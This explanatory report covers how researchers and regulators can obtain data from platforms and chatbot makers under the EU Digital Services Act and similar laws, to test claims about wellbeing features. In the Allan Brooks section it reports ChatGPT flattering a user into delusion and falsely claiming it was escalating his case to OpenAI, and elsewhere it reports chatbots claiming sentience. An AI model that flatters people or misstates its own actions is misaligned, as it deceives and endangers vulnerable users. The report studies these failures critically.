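Companies hold records that could settle some of the questions these experiments left open, such as who closed an app after a reminder and who reopened it ten minutes later. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to request data from very large services, Article 40(12) for publicly visible data and Article 40(4) for non-public data. Users can also give researchers copies of their own data, or answer questions, without the company's permission.

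### Public data

Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, and the platform decides whether to grant access. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need to study systemic risks.

Researchers can use public posts to check claims about content. If a platform says it removes posts that promote self-harm, they can collect such posts and see how many are still up a week later. Public data is little help in checking claims about wellbeing features, because dismissing a break reminder leaves no public trace. It is even less useful for chatbots, since nearly all conversations are private.

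Platforms have also been slow to cooperate. According to company figures cited by Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, who study the DSA's access rules, TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. The companies don't give the common reasons for rejection, so the increases may reflect better applications or more lenient reviewers. In a small and unrepresentative set of reports from applicants, X took an average of 69 days to decide, TikTok 32 and YouTube 13, though only three of the reports concerned YouTube.

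Approval doesn't guarantee usable data. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a research organisation in Berlin, objects that TikTok makes civil society researchers work in a "clean room", a closed computing environment where TikTok checks every script and lets only aggregated results out. Meta also limits exports to aggregated results. These precautions seem excessive for posts that anyone with an account can read, though they make sense for private messages. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, complains that X regularly refuses requests, and that Meta and TikTok have supplied poor data or made access extremely difficult.

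So far the Commission has punished only X over this, fining it €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches of the DSA. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* lists these as obstructing research, the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, and a lack of transparency about advertising. The Commission's reasoning may matter more than the amount. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, it decided that charging researchers for public data can unlawfully restrict their work, and that researchers don't need to belong to an institution to ask for the data.

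The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on the same subject, meaning it provisionally believes they broke the law. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains that both may contest the findings or offer remedies before any decision. When the Commission summarised its enforcement on research data in May 2026, it mentioned the fine for X and commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, but no decision against Meta or TikTok. In November TikTok received its fifth preliminary finding under the DSA, over its recommendations. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) noted that the company had still faced no far-reaching consequences.

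Researchers can also go to court themselves. X refused to give Democracy Reporting International data about the Hungarian parliamentary elections, and the group won in the Berlin Court of Appeal with help from Hausfeld, the law firm that wrote *Data access under the DSA*. Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* explains that the court recognised a right to public data that researchers can enforce where they are based. A team in Berlin therefore doesn't have to sue in Ireland, where most large platforms have their EU headquarters.

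### Non-public data, step by step

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act is the relevant route for researchers studying wellbeing features, because it covers data on what people saw, what they did next and what the company knew about it. Applicants must become vetted researchers, a status that a national regulator grants for one specific project. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure.

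A researcher starts with the platform's data catalogue, a public description of the data the platform holds. The catalogue should cover the risks in the company's risk assessment and the measures it has taken against them, so a platform that lists a time reminder as a safeguard should describe its data on that reminder. Researchers may ask for data that isn't in the catalogue.

Researchers then apply through the Commission's online portal. They can send the application to the regulator in their own country or the one where the platform is established. Only the platform's regulator can decide on the application, and for most platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants needn't live in the EU, but their research must concern risks there. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

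The regulator checks that the applicants have:

- proved that they belong to a research organisation
- declared their independence from commercial interests and disclosed the project's funding
- described the data they want, and shown that they need it and for how long
- identified the risks to privacy and confidentiality, and planned how to keep the data secure
- promised to publish their results free of charge

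The regulator has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to either explain a refusal or send the platform a *reasoned request*, a formal demand that specifies the data, how the researchers will access it, and the start and end dates of access. The regulator may take longer if it gives reasons. It publishes a summary of each request on the portal, so other researchers can see what it has approved.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify tighter security. If the platform disagrees with the outcome, it can go to court or ask for mediation at its own expense, though the regulator may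 decline mediation.

If every stage used its full time limit, an application would take 145 working days and 30 calendar days:

80 (regulator's decision) + 5 (to request mediation) + 20 (to appoint a mediator) + 40 (mediation) = 145 working days

That comes to about 33 weeks, not counting extensions, public holidays or court cases.

The regulator decides how the researchers get access. For less sensitive data, the platform might send them the files. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data on someone else's system and can't take the raw records away. Whoever runs the environment must log every access and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform must also supply documents that explain the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes.

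### The first year

The data access route opened at the end of October 2025, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced in *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025). AlgorithmWatch applied on the first day for Google's figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the AI-generated summary.

Researchers at two Dutch universities also applied as soon as the portal went online. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, on five of seven criteria. The regulator found that the team had not proved its vetted status, said enough about its commercial independence, met the security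 requirements, justified the data and time frames it requested, or explained what it would publish.

Two of the researchers had already taken part in a pilot project on these rules, and their security plan followed the standards they had used to win research grants. They still accept much of the blame. For example, they failed to prove their university affiliations because they sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't officially use. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They advise treating an application as a legal case and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

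That is a lot to ask of a small team. Klinger and colleagues add that applicants need funding in place first, but before paying for a project, funders often want to know that it will get its data.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for access to platform data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and common topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. An official told Brandstätter, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), that nobody had yet obtained any data but that regulators were getting closer to approving a request.

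An application filed on the first day could have gone through every stage, including mediation, by about the end of June. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, that there was still no approval in mid-September. Weller said regulators asked several rounds of questions before they would even consider approving an application, and she called the platforms' data catalogues highly superficial.

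Almost eleven months after the vetted route opened, no one had used it to test a company's wellbeing claim. The platforms are only partly to blame. Their poor catalogues make it hard for applicants to describe the data precisely, but no application had got far enough for a platform to contest it, so it remains unknown how hard companies will fight requests.

Researchers in Britain are worse off. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that a taskforce set up by a national research programme found that they still face significant barriers to the social media data they need to study children's wellbeing. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who could independently establish whether the default time limits that Meta recently agreed to in the United States work. She led the writing of the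 taskforce's report, so she has a stake in its proposals, but her question is the right one to ask about any time limit.

### What a request about a break reminder could look like

Suppose researchers want to know whether Instagram's 60-minute reminder changes how teenagers in the EU use the app. Their best option is to ask whether Meta has already run an experiment. The Commission's regulation names the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers can request. If Meta withheld the reminder from a random group, the researchers could ask for the records of both groups:

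| Data requested | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A random code for each account, with the user's age in months and country | To follow the same account over time without knowing whose it is |
| The group to which Meta assigned the account | To compare teenagers who got the reminder with similar ones who didn't |
| When each reminder appeared, and when the user dismissed it or closed the app | To check that the reminder works and see how people respond |
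| The start and end of each visit | To calculate total use, late-night use and quick returns |
| Other limits and parental controls in force | To avoid crediting the reminder with their effects |
| A log of changes to the reminder | To avoid mixing different versions |

The researchers don't need names, messages, posts or the videos anyone watched. Leaving these out protects the teenagers and makes it easier to show that the request is proportionate.

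The period could run from four weeks before the experiment to 12 weeks after it began. The earlier weeks show how much each teenager used Instagram to begin with, and 12 weeks should be long enough to see whether people start to ignore the reminder. The researchers could justify the size of their sample with the calculation used earlier for TikTok's limit, in which detecting a change of 1.5 minutes a day took about 56,000 teenagers in each group. If the correlation between teenagers' use before and during the experiment is 0.7, adjusting for earlier use cuts that number by about half:

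56,000 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 29,000

The researchers could therefore measure the average effect with 30,000 accounts in each group, without requesting data on every teenager in Europe. The heaviest-using tenth of each group would be 3,000 accounts. If their use varied as much as everyone else's, the study could detect a change of about five minutes a day among them. Heavy users' use probably varies more, so the researchers might request extra accounts from that group and explain why.

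Meta may never have run such an experiment, and Article 40(4) doesn't let researchers make it run one, so they might need another comparison. One option is to compare younger teenagers with 18-year-olds, who don't get the default reminder, just after their 60th minute of use. Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 younger teenagers who reach 60 minutes close the app within the next minute, compared with 20 of every 1,000 18-year-olds. The reminder would seem to make an extra 60 in every 1,000 leave. If 40 of those 60 were back within ten minutes, only about 20 in 1,000 would have taken a real break.

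Comparing people's total use before and after their 18th birthday is less reliable because Instagram lifts several other restrictions at the same age, such as silencing notifications at night. The researchers therefore couldn't attribute any change to the reminder alone. False birthdays are a problem for both comparisons, because some of the supposed 18-year-olds will be younger teenagers.

To protect privacy, the researchers could propose a secure processing environment where each of them has a separate login, can export only averages for groups of at least, say, 20 people, and loses access on a fixed date. They would also need a legal basis for using personal data, and a written assessment of the risks to the teenagers would strengthen the application. Given the Dutch team's experience, they would be wise to explain each field and each week of data separately.

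Meta might reply that it doesn't record whether people dismiss the reminder. It would have to give evidence for that, but the answer would still be useful, because without such data Meta could hardly know that its reminder works.

Even a perfect version of this study would measure only use, since Instagram's logs don't record how anyone feels or sleeps. To study those, researchers would have to recruit teenagers who agreed to answer surveys and have their answers linked to their records. The regulation encourages combining platform data with other sources, but a study that needs consent would probably be much smaller.

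### What researchers could ask OpenAI

Researchers should be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT from around the start of 2027, when its main DSA duties apply. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator would presumably decide on them. It would have until around the end of April to decide on an application filed in early January. Under the time limits, researchers would have an answer by about September even with mediation, months before the public can read the first audit. The record so far suggests that the process will take longer than this.

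Most of the fields in the Instagram example would also apply to ChatGPT's break suggestions: when each appeared, how long the person had been chatting, whether they stopped, and when they came back. OpenAI already runs A/B tests on live traffic, so researchers could ask whether any of these tests covered the suggestions. They would need data on total use over several weeks, not just on single visits.

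Platform data would also let researchers check some claims that they can't check with a test account. OpenAI, for example, aims to finish the human review of a Trusted Contact alert in under an hour. A researcher could ask when the system flagged each case and when the reviewer finished, without asking for any conversation text, and calculate how often OpenAI meets its target.

A third request could cover how OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says the non-public data researchers can seek includes internal documentation. That could include OpenAI's written standards and its detectors' error rates, which an outsider would need to judge the estimate of 0.07% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI might object that publishing these would help people evade its safeguards. That would be a reason to let researchers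 read them under secure conditions and publish only their conclusions.

Conversations would be the hardest data for researchers to get. They can reveal information about a person's health, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly, and removing the person's name doesn't make a long, intimate conversation anonymous. Counts would often be enough, for example to calculate what share of flagged conversations ended with a referral to a helpline.

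All of this depends on whether ChatGPT's designation as a search engine covers ordinary chat. If it covers only search, the safest requests would be about conversations where ChatGPT searched the web, such as how often it looked up a local crisis line for someone in distress. Requests about break suggestions or Trusted Contact would probably first be challenged as out of scope.

### Phone logs and chats that users donate

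Users can get their data without waiting for a regulator, because EU law entitles them to a copy of their personal data and many services let them download it. Researchers can ask volunteers to donate these files or to install an app that records their phone use. Klinger and colleagues consider donated data most useful for checking what platforms provide. For example, if a platform's records show that volunteers spent 40 minutes a day on its app and their phones show 60, one of the figures is wrong or the two measure different things.

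Phone logs measure usage time much more accurately than people's memories do. In a 2021 review of research on digital media use, Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between what people reported and what their devices recorded. This is why the best experiments on time limits, including those by Allcott and colleagues and the Danish competition authority, recorded use automatically. But technical problems with this method were one reason the Danish study could analyse only about two-thirds of the teenagers it recruited.

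The files that users download from platforms record more than time spent, but collecting them takes effort. *Promises and Pitfalls of Social Media Data Donations* (van Driel et al., 2022) describes gathering 110 Instagram files from 102 adolescents. A sample that size can show what the files contain and how teenagers differ, but it is far too small to measure an effect as slight as that of TikTok's time limit. Teenagers with something to hide from their parents or researchers are also the least likely to donate.

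Donated chatbot conversations are more sensitive still, and people often have a particular reason for donating them. Moore and colleagues collected chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. The researchers developed 28 categories and applied them to 391,562 messages. They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. In 21.2% of the chatbot's messages, it misrepresented itself as sentient.

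These percentages come from conversations that had already gone badly, so they can't show how many users have such conversations. They complement OpenAI's 0.07%, which doesn't show what happens in them. The sample has no comparison group of people who talked to the same chatbots for just as long without harm. It also leaves out people who deleted their chats, people who died, and people who wouldn't report harm because they still believe what the chatbot told them.

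### One man's transcript

The best-known single transcript belongs to Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness. He spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could endanger the internet. He later shared the conversation, which is more than a million words long, and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, analysed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

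Adler used classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had built for their joint research on emotional wellbeing and then made public. Each one uses an AI model to answer a narrow question about a message, such as whether the chatbot agrees unwaveringly with the user. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies for unwavering agreement and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was special.

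If Adler drew the messages at random, the margin of error on the 85% is about five percentage points, so the result is fairly precise for this conversation, but it isn't an estimate for ChatGPT in general. Adler also didn't compare this conversation with ordinary ones, in which ChatGPT may often agree with people because they are right. The classifiers make mistakes too, though probably not enough to change the overall finding.

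Adler also found that when Brooks realised he had been misled, ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. A user in trouble could have taken the claim as a promise that help was on its way. This finding needs no statistics, because a single transcript is enough to prove that ChatGPT made the claim.

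The analysis also suggests that OpenAI could have noticed the problem, since the classifiers were its own and running them over a conversation takes little computing power. But we can't tell from the transcript how many false alarms they would have raised among hundreds of millions of other users, which matters a great deal when the problem is rare. A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI to run its current detector on transcripts that users have donated, and to report whether the detector flags them and after how many messages. OpenAI could decline, because the law covers only data it already holds, but a refusal would be hard to explain when the users had consented.

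### Surveys of teenagers and parents

Only surveys can measure some of what wellbeing claims cover, such as whether someone feels lonely, sleeps badly or has had an upsetting conversation that no detector flagged. Surveys are also the quickest source. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. About a third of the users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

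That last figure is a reason for concern, but it covers everything from a clumsy joke to encouragement of self-harm. It also combines many products, so it can't confirm or refute any one company's claim. Researchers would learn more from a survey if they named the product, asked what happened and when, and repeated the questions after the company introduced a safeguard.

Parents' reports are a poor substitute for teenagers' own. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of the parents thought their child did. Parents who don't know their child uses a chatbot can't report on how well its safety features work.

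Companies often cite parents' opinions. In a survey that Meta commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos and published in 2025, more than nine in ten parents called Instagram's Teen Accounts helpful. The figure probably reflects parents' opinions accurately, but parents rarely see the protections in action. An audit that Fairplay published later that year found that many of Instagram's safety tools didn't work as Meta described.

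In a YouTube survey, 84% of parents who used its supervised accounts said the accounts gave them confidence. If one parent in five used the accounts, those confident parents would make up about 17% of all parents. The survey also leaves out parents who tried the controls and gave up before the survey, and their answers would probably have been less positive.

Even independent surveys miss some of the people who matter most. Researchers usually need a parent's permission to question a minor, which probably excludes teenagers who are hiding their chatbot use or whose parents contribute to their problems. Children under 13 who lied about their age seldom appear in surveys of teenagers, and someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

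People missing from the data can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's teenage users have a harmful experience and are half as likely as the others to answer a survey. The survey would show a rate of about 11%. If a new safeguard only made harmed teenagers as likely to answer as everyone else, the next survey would show 20%, and the safeguard would appear to have nearly doubled the rate of harm.

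## What regulators can demand

Donated data and surveys can show what happened to users, but not what the company knew about it. A regulator can order the company to say what it knew. The European Commission has used this power against TikTok and Meta, and American and Australian regulators have used similar powers to question the makers of companion chatbots.

### How a case under the Digital Services Act proceeds

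The Commission usually begins with a request for information. Under Article 67 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, a simple request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can also question others who may know about a suspected breach, including the company's auditor, so it could ask why the auditor accepted a weak benchmark. If a simple request isn't enough, the Commission can issue a formal decision that obliges the company to reply.

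A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, deliberately or through negligence, can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the text that Prighter reproduces. Ignoring a simple request carries no fine, but giving a false answer to one does, so a company that wants to hide something risks less by not replying until the Commission issues a formal decision. After that, a company that doesn't reply can also be fined up to 1%, and the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts Meta's 2025 turnover at roughly $201 billion, so a 1% fine would be about $2 billion and the daily penalty could reach about $27.5 million.

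These sums are large, but the maximum fine for breaking the DSA's main duties is higher, at 6% of turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta. A company with a damaging experiment in its files might therefore be tempted to leave it out of its answer. This would be a considerable risk, because former employees could reveal the experiment or the Commission could find it in an inspection. Article 69 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) allows officials to enter a company's premises, copy its records and demand explanations of its algorithms.

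If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and later send the company preliminary findings. These set out the Commission's case, but they are not a ruling that the company broke the law, and they don't require it to change anything. News reports sometimes present preliminary findings as rulings. In the headline of Stanciuc's article, for example, the EU says that autoplay and infinite scroll "are illegal", although the Commission had reached only a provisional view about how two apps use them.

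The company can then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while a board of national regulators gives its opinion. The company may also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, they become legally binding and the case closes without a ruling on whether the company broke the law. Otherwise the Commission can drop the case or issue a non-compliance decision, with or without a fine. The company can challenge that decision in court. If the decision is about systemic risks, the company must also draw up a plan to fix the problem and pay for an independent audit of whether it did so.

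The public sees little of this:

| Stage | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Sometimes a press release on the subject of the request, but not the company's answer |
| Inspection | Little or nothing |
| Preliminary findings | A press release of a page or two, and perhaps a redacted text much later |
| The company's reply | Whatever the company tells the press |
| Binding commitments | The main content of the decision, without confidential information |
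| Non-compliance decision | The main content and any penalty, without confidential information |

The Commission announced its findings on TikTok's design in February 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) noted that a month later it had still not published the findings themselves. Officials had to redact them first.

### TikTok Lite's rewards

The Commission's first completed DSA case was about a feature that encouraged people to spend more time on an app. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, which they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok said only adults could take part.

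Very large services must assess the risks of significant new functions before launch. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its assessment for TikTok Lite. Five days later it opened formal proceedings, accusing TikTok of launching the app's rewards programme without first assessing its addictive effects, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within two days. In August it promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the promise. The Commission made those commitments binding 105 days after opening the case.

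The case moved quickly because the Commission mainly needed to show that a document was missing, and didn't have to prove that the points made anyone watch more. The outcome is therefore poor evidence about whether reward programmes harm people, though it does suggest strongly that TikTok couldn't readily show it had considered the question. The commitment is also easy for outsiders to check, since anyone in Madrid can open the app and see whether it offers points.

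### Time limits and parental controls

The later cases are about wellbeing features that companies advertise to parents. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, a press release from 6 February 2026, the European Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users. In its risk assessment, TikTok allegedly disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

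The Commission also found that TikTok's time management tools did not seem to help people control their use, because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". Parental controls might not work either, since parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommendations.

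TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and promised to challenge them by every available means. The statement contained no data on whether the tools work. The only experiment made public, TikTok's own test of its 60-minute limit, supports the Commission, but the press release doesn't show whether officials had seen it.

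On 10 July the Commission reached much the same provisional view of Meta. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta's risk assessment did not consider features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta also disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how tuning formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The time management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, "can be easily dismissed and do not lead to a meaningful reduction" in use. Parental controls worked only for parents with enough technical knowledge and time. The Commission was also unimpressed by the tips and mental health links that Meta puts in a separate safety centre.

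These findings challenge what Meta tells parents about Teen Accounts, and the Commission reached them with access to internal data that can't be obtained from test accounts. But it published no numbers. It described its evidence almost identically in both cases: the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, answers to several requests for information, a review of the scientific literature, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. Readers can't tell which evidence supports which finding.

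Outsiders can check some of the findings. Anyone with a phone can see how easy a reminder is to dismiss, or look for infinite scroll in the public version of a risk assessment, if the company hasn't redacted the passage. Testing the claim that Meta's tools don't meaningfully reduce use requires usage data or an experiment, because the claim is about an average effect. The Commission may have very good evidence for it, such as an A/B test by Meta, or it may have inferred the claim from how easily people can dismiss the reminder and from studies of other apps.

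The announcements also don't specify how large a reduction would be meaningful. TikTok's limit cut use by 1.4%, while six-second pauses cut Danish teenagers' use of social media by 36%. Most people would call the first trivial and the second substantial, but a company that cut use by 8% wouldn't know whether it had complied. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) similarly complains that under the DSA generally, regulators have to prove that a company failed without having first set clear enough standards.

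An EU spokesperson said, according to Verfassungsblog, that TikTok is by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds. But TikTok might also be their most-used platform during the day. To show that its design keeps teenagers awake, the Commission would need to show that a larger share of their TikTok use happens at night than of their use of other apps, or that they sleep less because of TikTok.

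The legal basis for the findings is also disputed. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the basis of the Meta findings contestable and describes their importance as largely strategic and symbolic. But the earlier article on the same site argues that the DSA's duty to assess risks to minors and to mental wellbeing covers addictive design. It cites the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which call for autoplay to be off by default. That reading seems more natural, since the DSA specifically mentions the design of a service. A court could still accept it and annul an order to remove infinite scroll as disproportionate. Winning such a case wouldn't show that Meta's time reminders work.

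By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not reached a final decision on either company's time tools. Meta also faces preliminary findings from April about keeping out children under 13, and a continuing investigation into its recommendations.

### TikTok's recommendations

The November 2026 case is about TikTok's "For You" feed, which selects videos by predicting what will hold a user's attention. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission provisionally concluded that the feed can lead people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

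TikTok tells users that they can change what they see, but the Commission found these controls weak. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. They also judged that TikTok's "dispersion" system, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, is ineffective.

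The Commission gave more detail about its evidence this time. Officials obtained internal documents and data, and worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design to analyse about 20,000 videos. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend, because the alleged harm comes from seeing such videos repeatedly. They said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm.

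In a sample of 20,000 videos, the number of accounts matters more than the number of videos. Suppose the Commission collected 100 videos from each of 200 randomly chosen accounts, and half of the accounts fell into a rabbit hole. The margin of error on that half would be about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 videos from each of 20 accounts, it would be about 22 points. Either sample could prove that rabbit holes happen and that "not interested" fails to stop them, but only the first would give a useful estimate of how often accounts fall into them. Officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. That concern is reasonable, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to repeat the tests.

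Outsiders can run similar tests. Amnesty International, whose research Dittmer describes, found that the feed on a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones within an hour, including some about suicidal thoughts. This finding makes the Commission's description more credible than the Commission's own summary does.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, compared TikTok's published risk assessment for 2025 with the Commission's findings. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" could harm wellbeing even if every video followed the rules. It rated a category called "Online Engagement Risks" as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. That category covers dangerous challenges and excessive use as well as rabbit holes, so readers can't tell how TikTok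 rated rabbit holes alone.

TikTok supported the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove. If TikTok doubled its removals while the typical run of weight-loss videos grew from five to 50, the evidence it cited would look better even though the problem had grown worse. Isola also found that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by their effect.

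TikTok may well have had better evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review that described a control group of about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned that group at random, it could compare how often people in each group saw ten similar videos in a row. A regulator can demand this kind of comparison, which test accounts can't supply. However, getting this evidence left millions of people without a safeguard for as long as the experiment ran.

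TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works, but it didn't identify which statements it meant. It can now answer in writing. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on what users say they want, and test the algorithm regularly. Regular testing could help outsiders most, because auditors and vetted researchers would have specific results to ask for.

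In separate preliminary findings on 24 July, the Commission objected that minors can make their TikTok accounts public. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that even people without a TikTok account may then be able to see what these minors post. Outsiders can easily verify this, unlike the effect of a time limit.

### Authorities outside the EU

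Other regulators can also demand internal information, and some have questioned chatbot companies, which the Commission's main DSA cases haven't yet reached.

| Authority | What it has demanded | What it has made public |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | In September 2025, answers from seven companies about companion chatbots | The companies' names and the questions; apparently no findings yet |
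| US state attorneys general | In June 2026, information from OpenAI about users' safety | Almost nothing |
| eSafety, Australia | In October 2025, answers from four companion-chatbot companies about protecting children | The companies' names; it usually also publishes summaries of their answers |
| Ofcom, UK | Data on services' safety measures, including TikTok's parental controls | Reports on the industry, and decisions to fine companies |

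The FTC sent its orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm before and after launch, how they make money from engagement, and what they do to protect children. Those questions closely match the gaps in the companies' public claims. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law, so the orders are not evidence of wrongdoing. The results may take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, which mostly described the companies' practices without naming them.

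The state investigation is even less transparent. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that several states had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and pointed to its age prediction and parental controls. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and got no reply. The subpoena shows that the states were concerned enough to investigate, but it isn't evidence for or against anything OpenAI says about those features.

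Australia's eSafety sent its notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Companies that don't answer can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. In 2023, eSafety imposed a A$610,500 fine on X for failing to properly answer some of its questions about child abuse material. eSafety's summaries are useful because they show which company gave each answer. If a company tells eSafety that it scans every conversation for signs of self-harm, outsiders can test the claim, and the company can't easily dismiss it later as loose marketing language. But eSafety still relies largely on what the companies tell it.

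A British case shows how hard it can be to spot a false answer. In 2023 Ofcom asked TikTok how many people used Family Pairing, its parental control feature, for a report comparing how platforms protect children. TikTok supplied figures in September. In December it told Ofcom they were wrong, but it did not provide accurate ones until March 2024. Ofcom fined the company £1.875 million and had to leave the figures out of the report.

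Ofcom learned of the error from TikTok. If TikTok had said nothing, parents might still be reading the wrong number in an official report. The figures covered only how many people used the feature, which is about the easiest thing for a company to count. A figure for how often a chatbot mishandles a crisis would depend on definitions, detectors and graders, so a company could get it wrong in many more ways.

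Britain's newer Online Safety Act goes further. Ofcom can require a company to run a test and report the result, and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can face prosecution if their company doesn't comply with an information request. The power to order a test could matter more than the fines. If a company has never measured whether its break reminder works, Ofcom could make it do so, which vetted researchers can't, at least for services the act covers.

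### How long it takes and what stays hidden

Regulators can get internal evidence faster than researchers can. The Commission gave TikTok a day to produce its assessment of TikTok Lite, whereas an application by vetted researchers can take 33 weeks even if everyone meets the deadlines. Turning that evidence into a public conclusion takes far longer. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach preliminary findings on addictive design. It opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took 32 months to reach findings on recommendations.

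A decision takes longer still. The Commission fined X about 17 months after sending it preliminary findings, and fined Temu after about ten months. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's time tools would come between December 2026 and July 2027, and one on Meta's between May and December 2027. Isola told Stokel-Walker that the process could take a year or more. By the time the Commission decides, TikTok and Meta may have redesigned the tools it examined.

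The Commission also has to choose its targets. Officials admitted to Martin that other platforms push users into rabbit holes too, but declined to discuss them. Parents therefore can't take the lack of announced findings against YouTube or Snapchat as evidence that their tools are better. The press releases also don't mention any tool that investigators found to work, although investigators presumably looked at some. Reporting only the failures gives parents an incomplete picture, as does a company's publishing only its good results.

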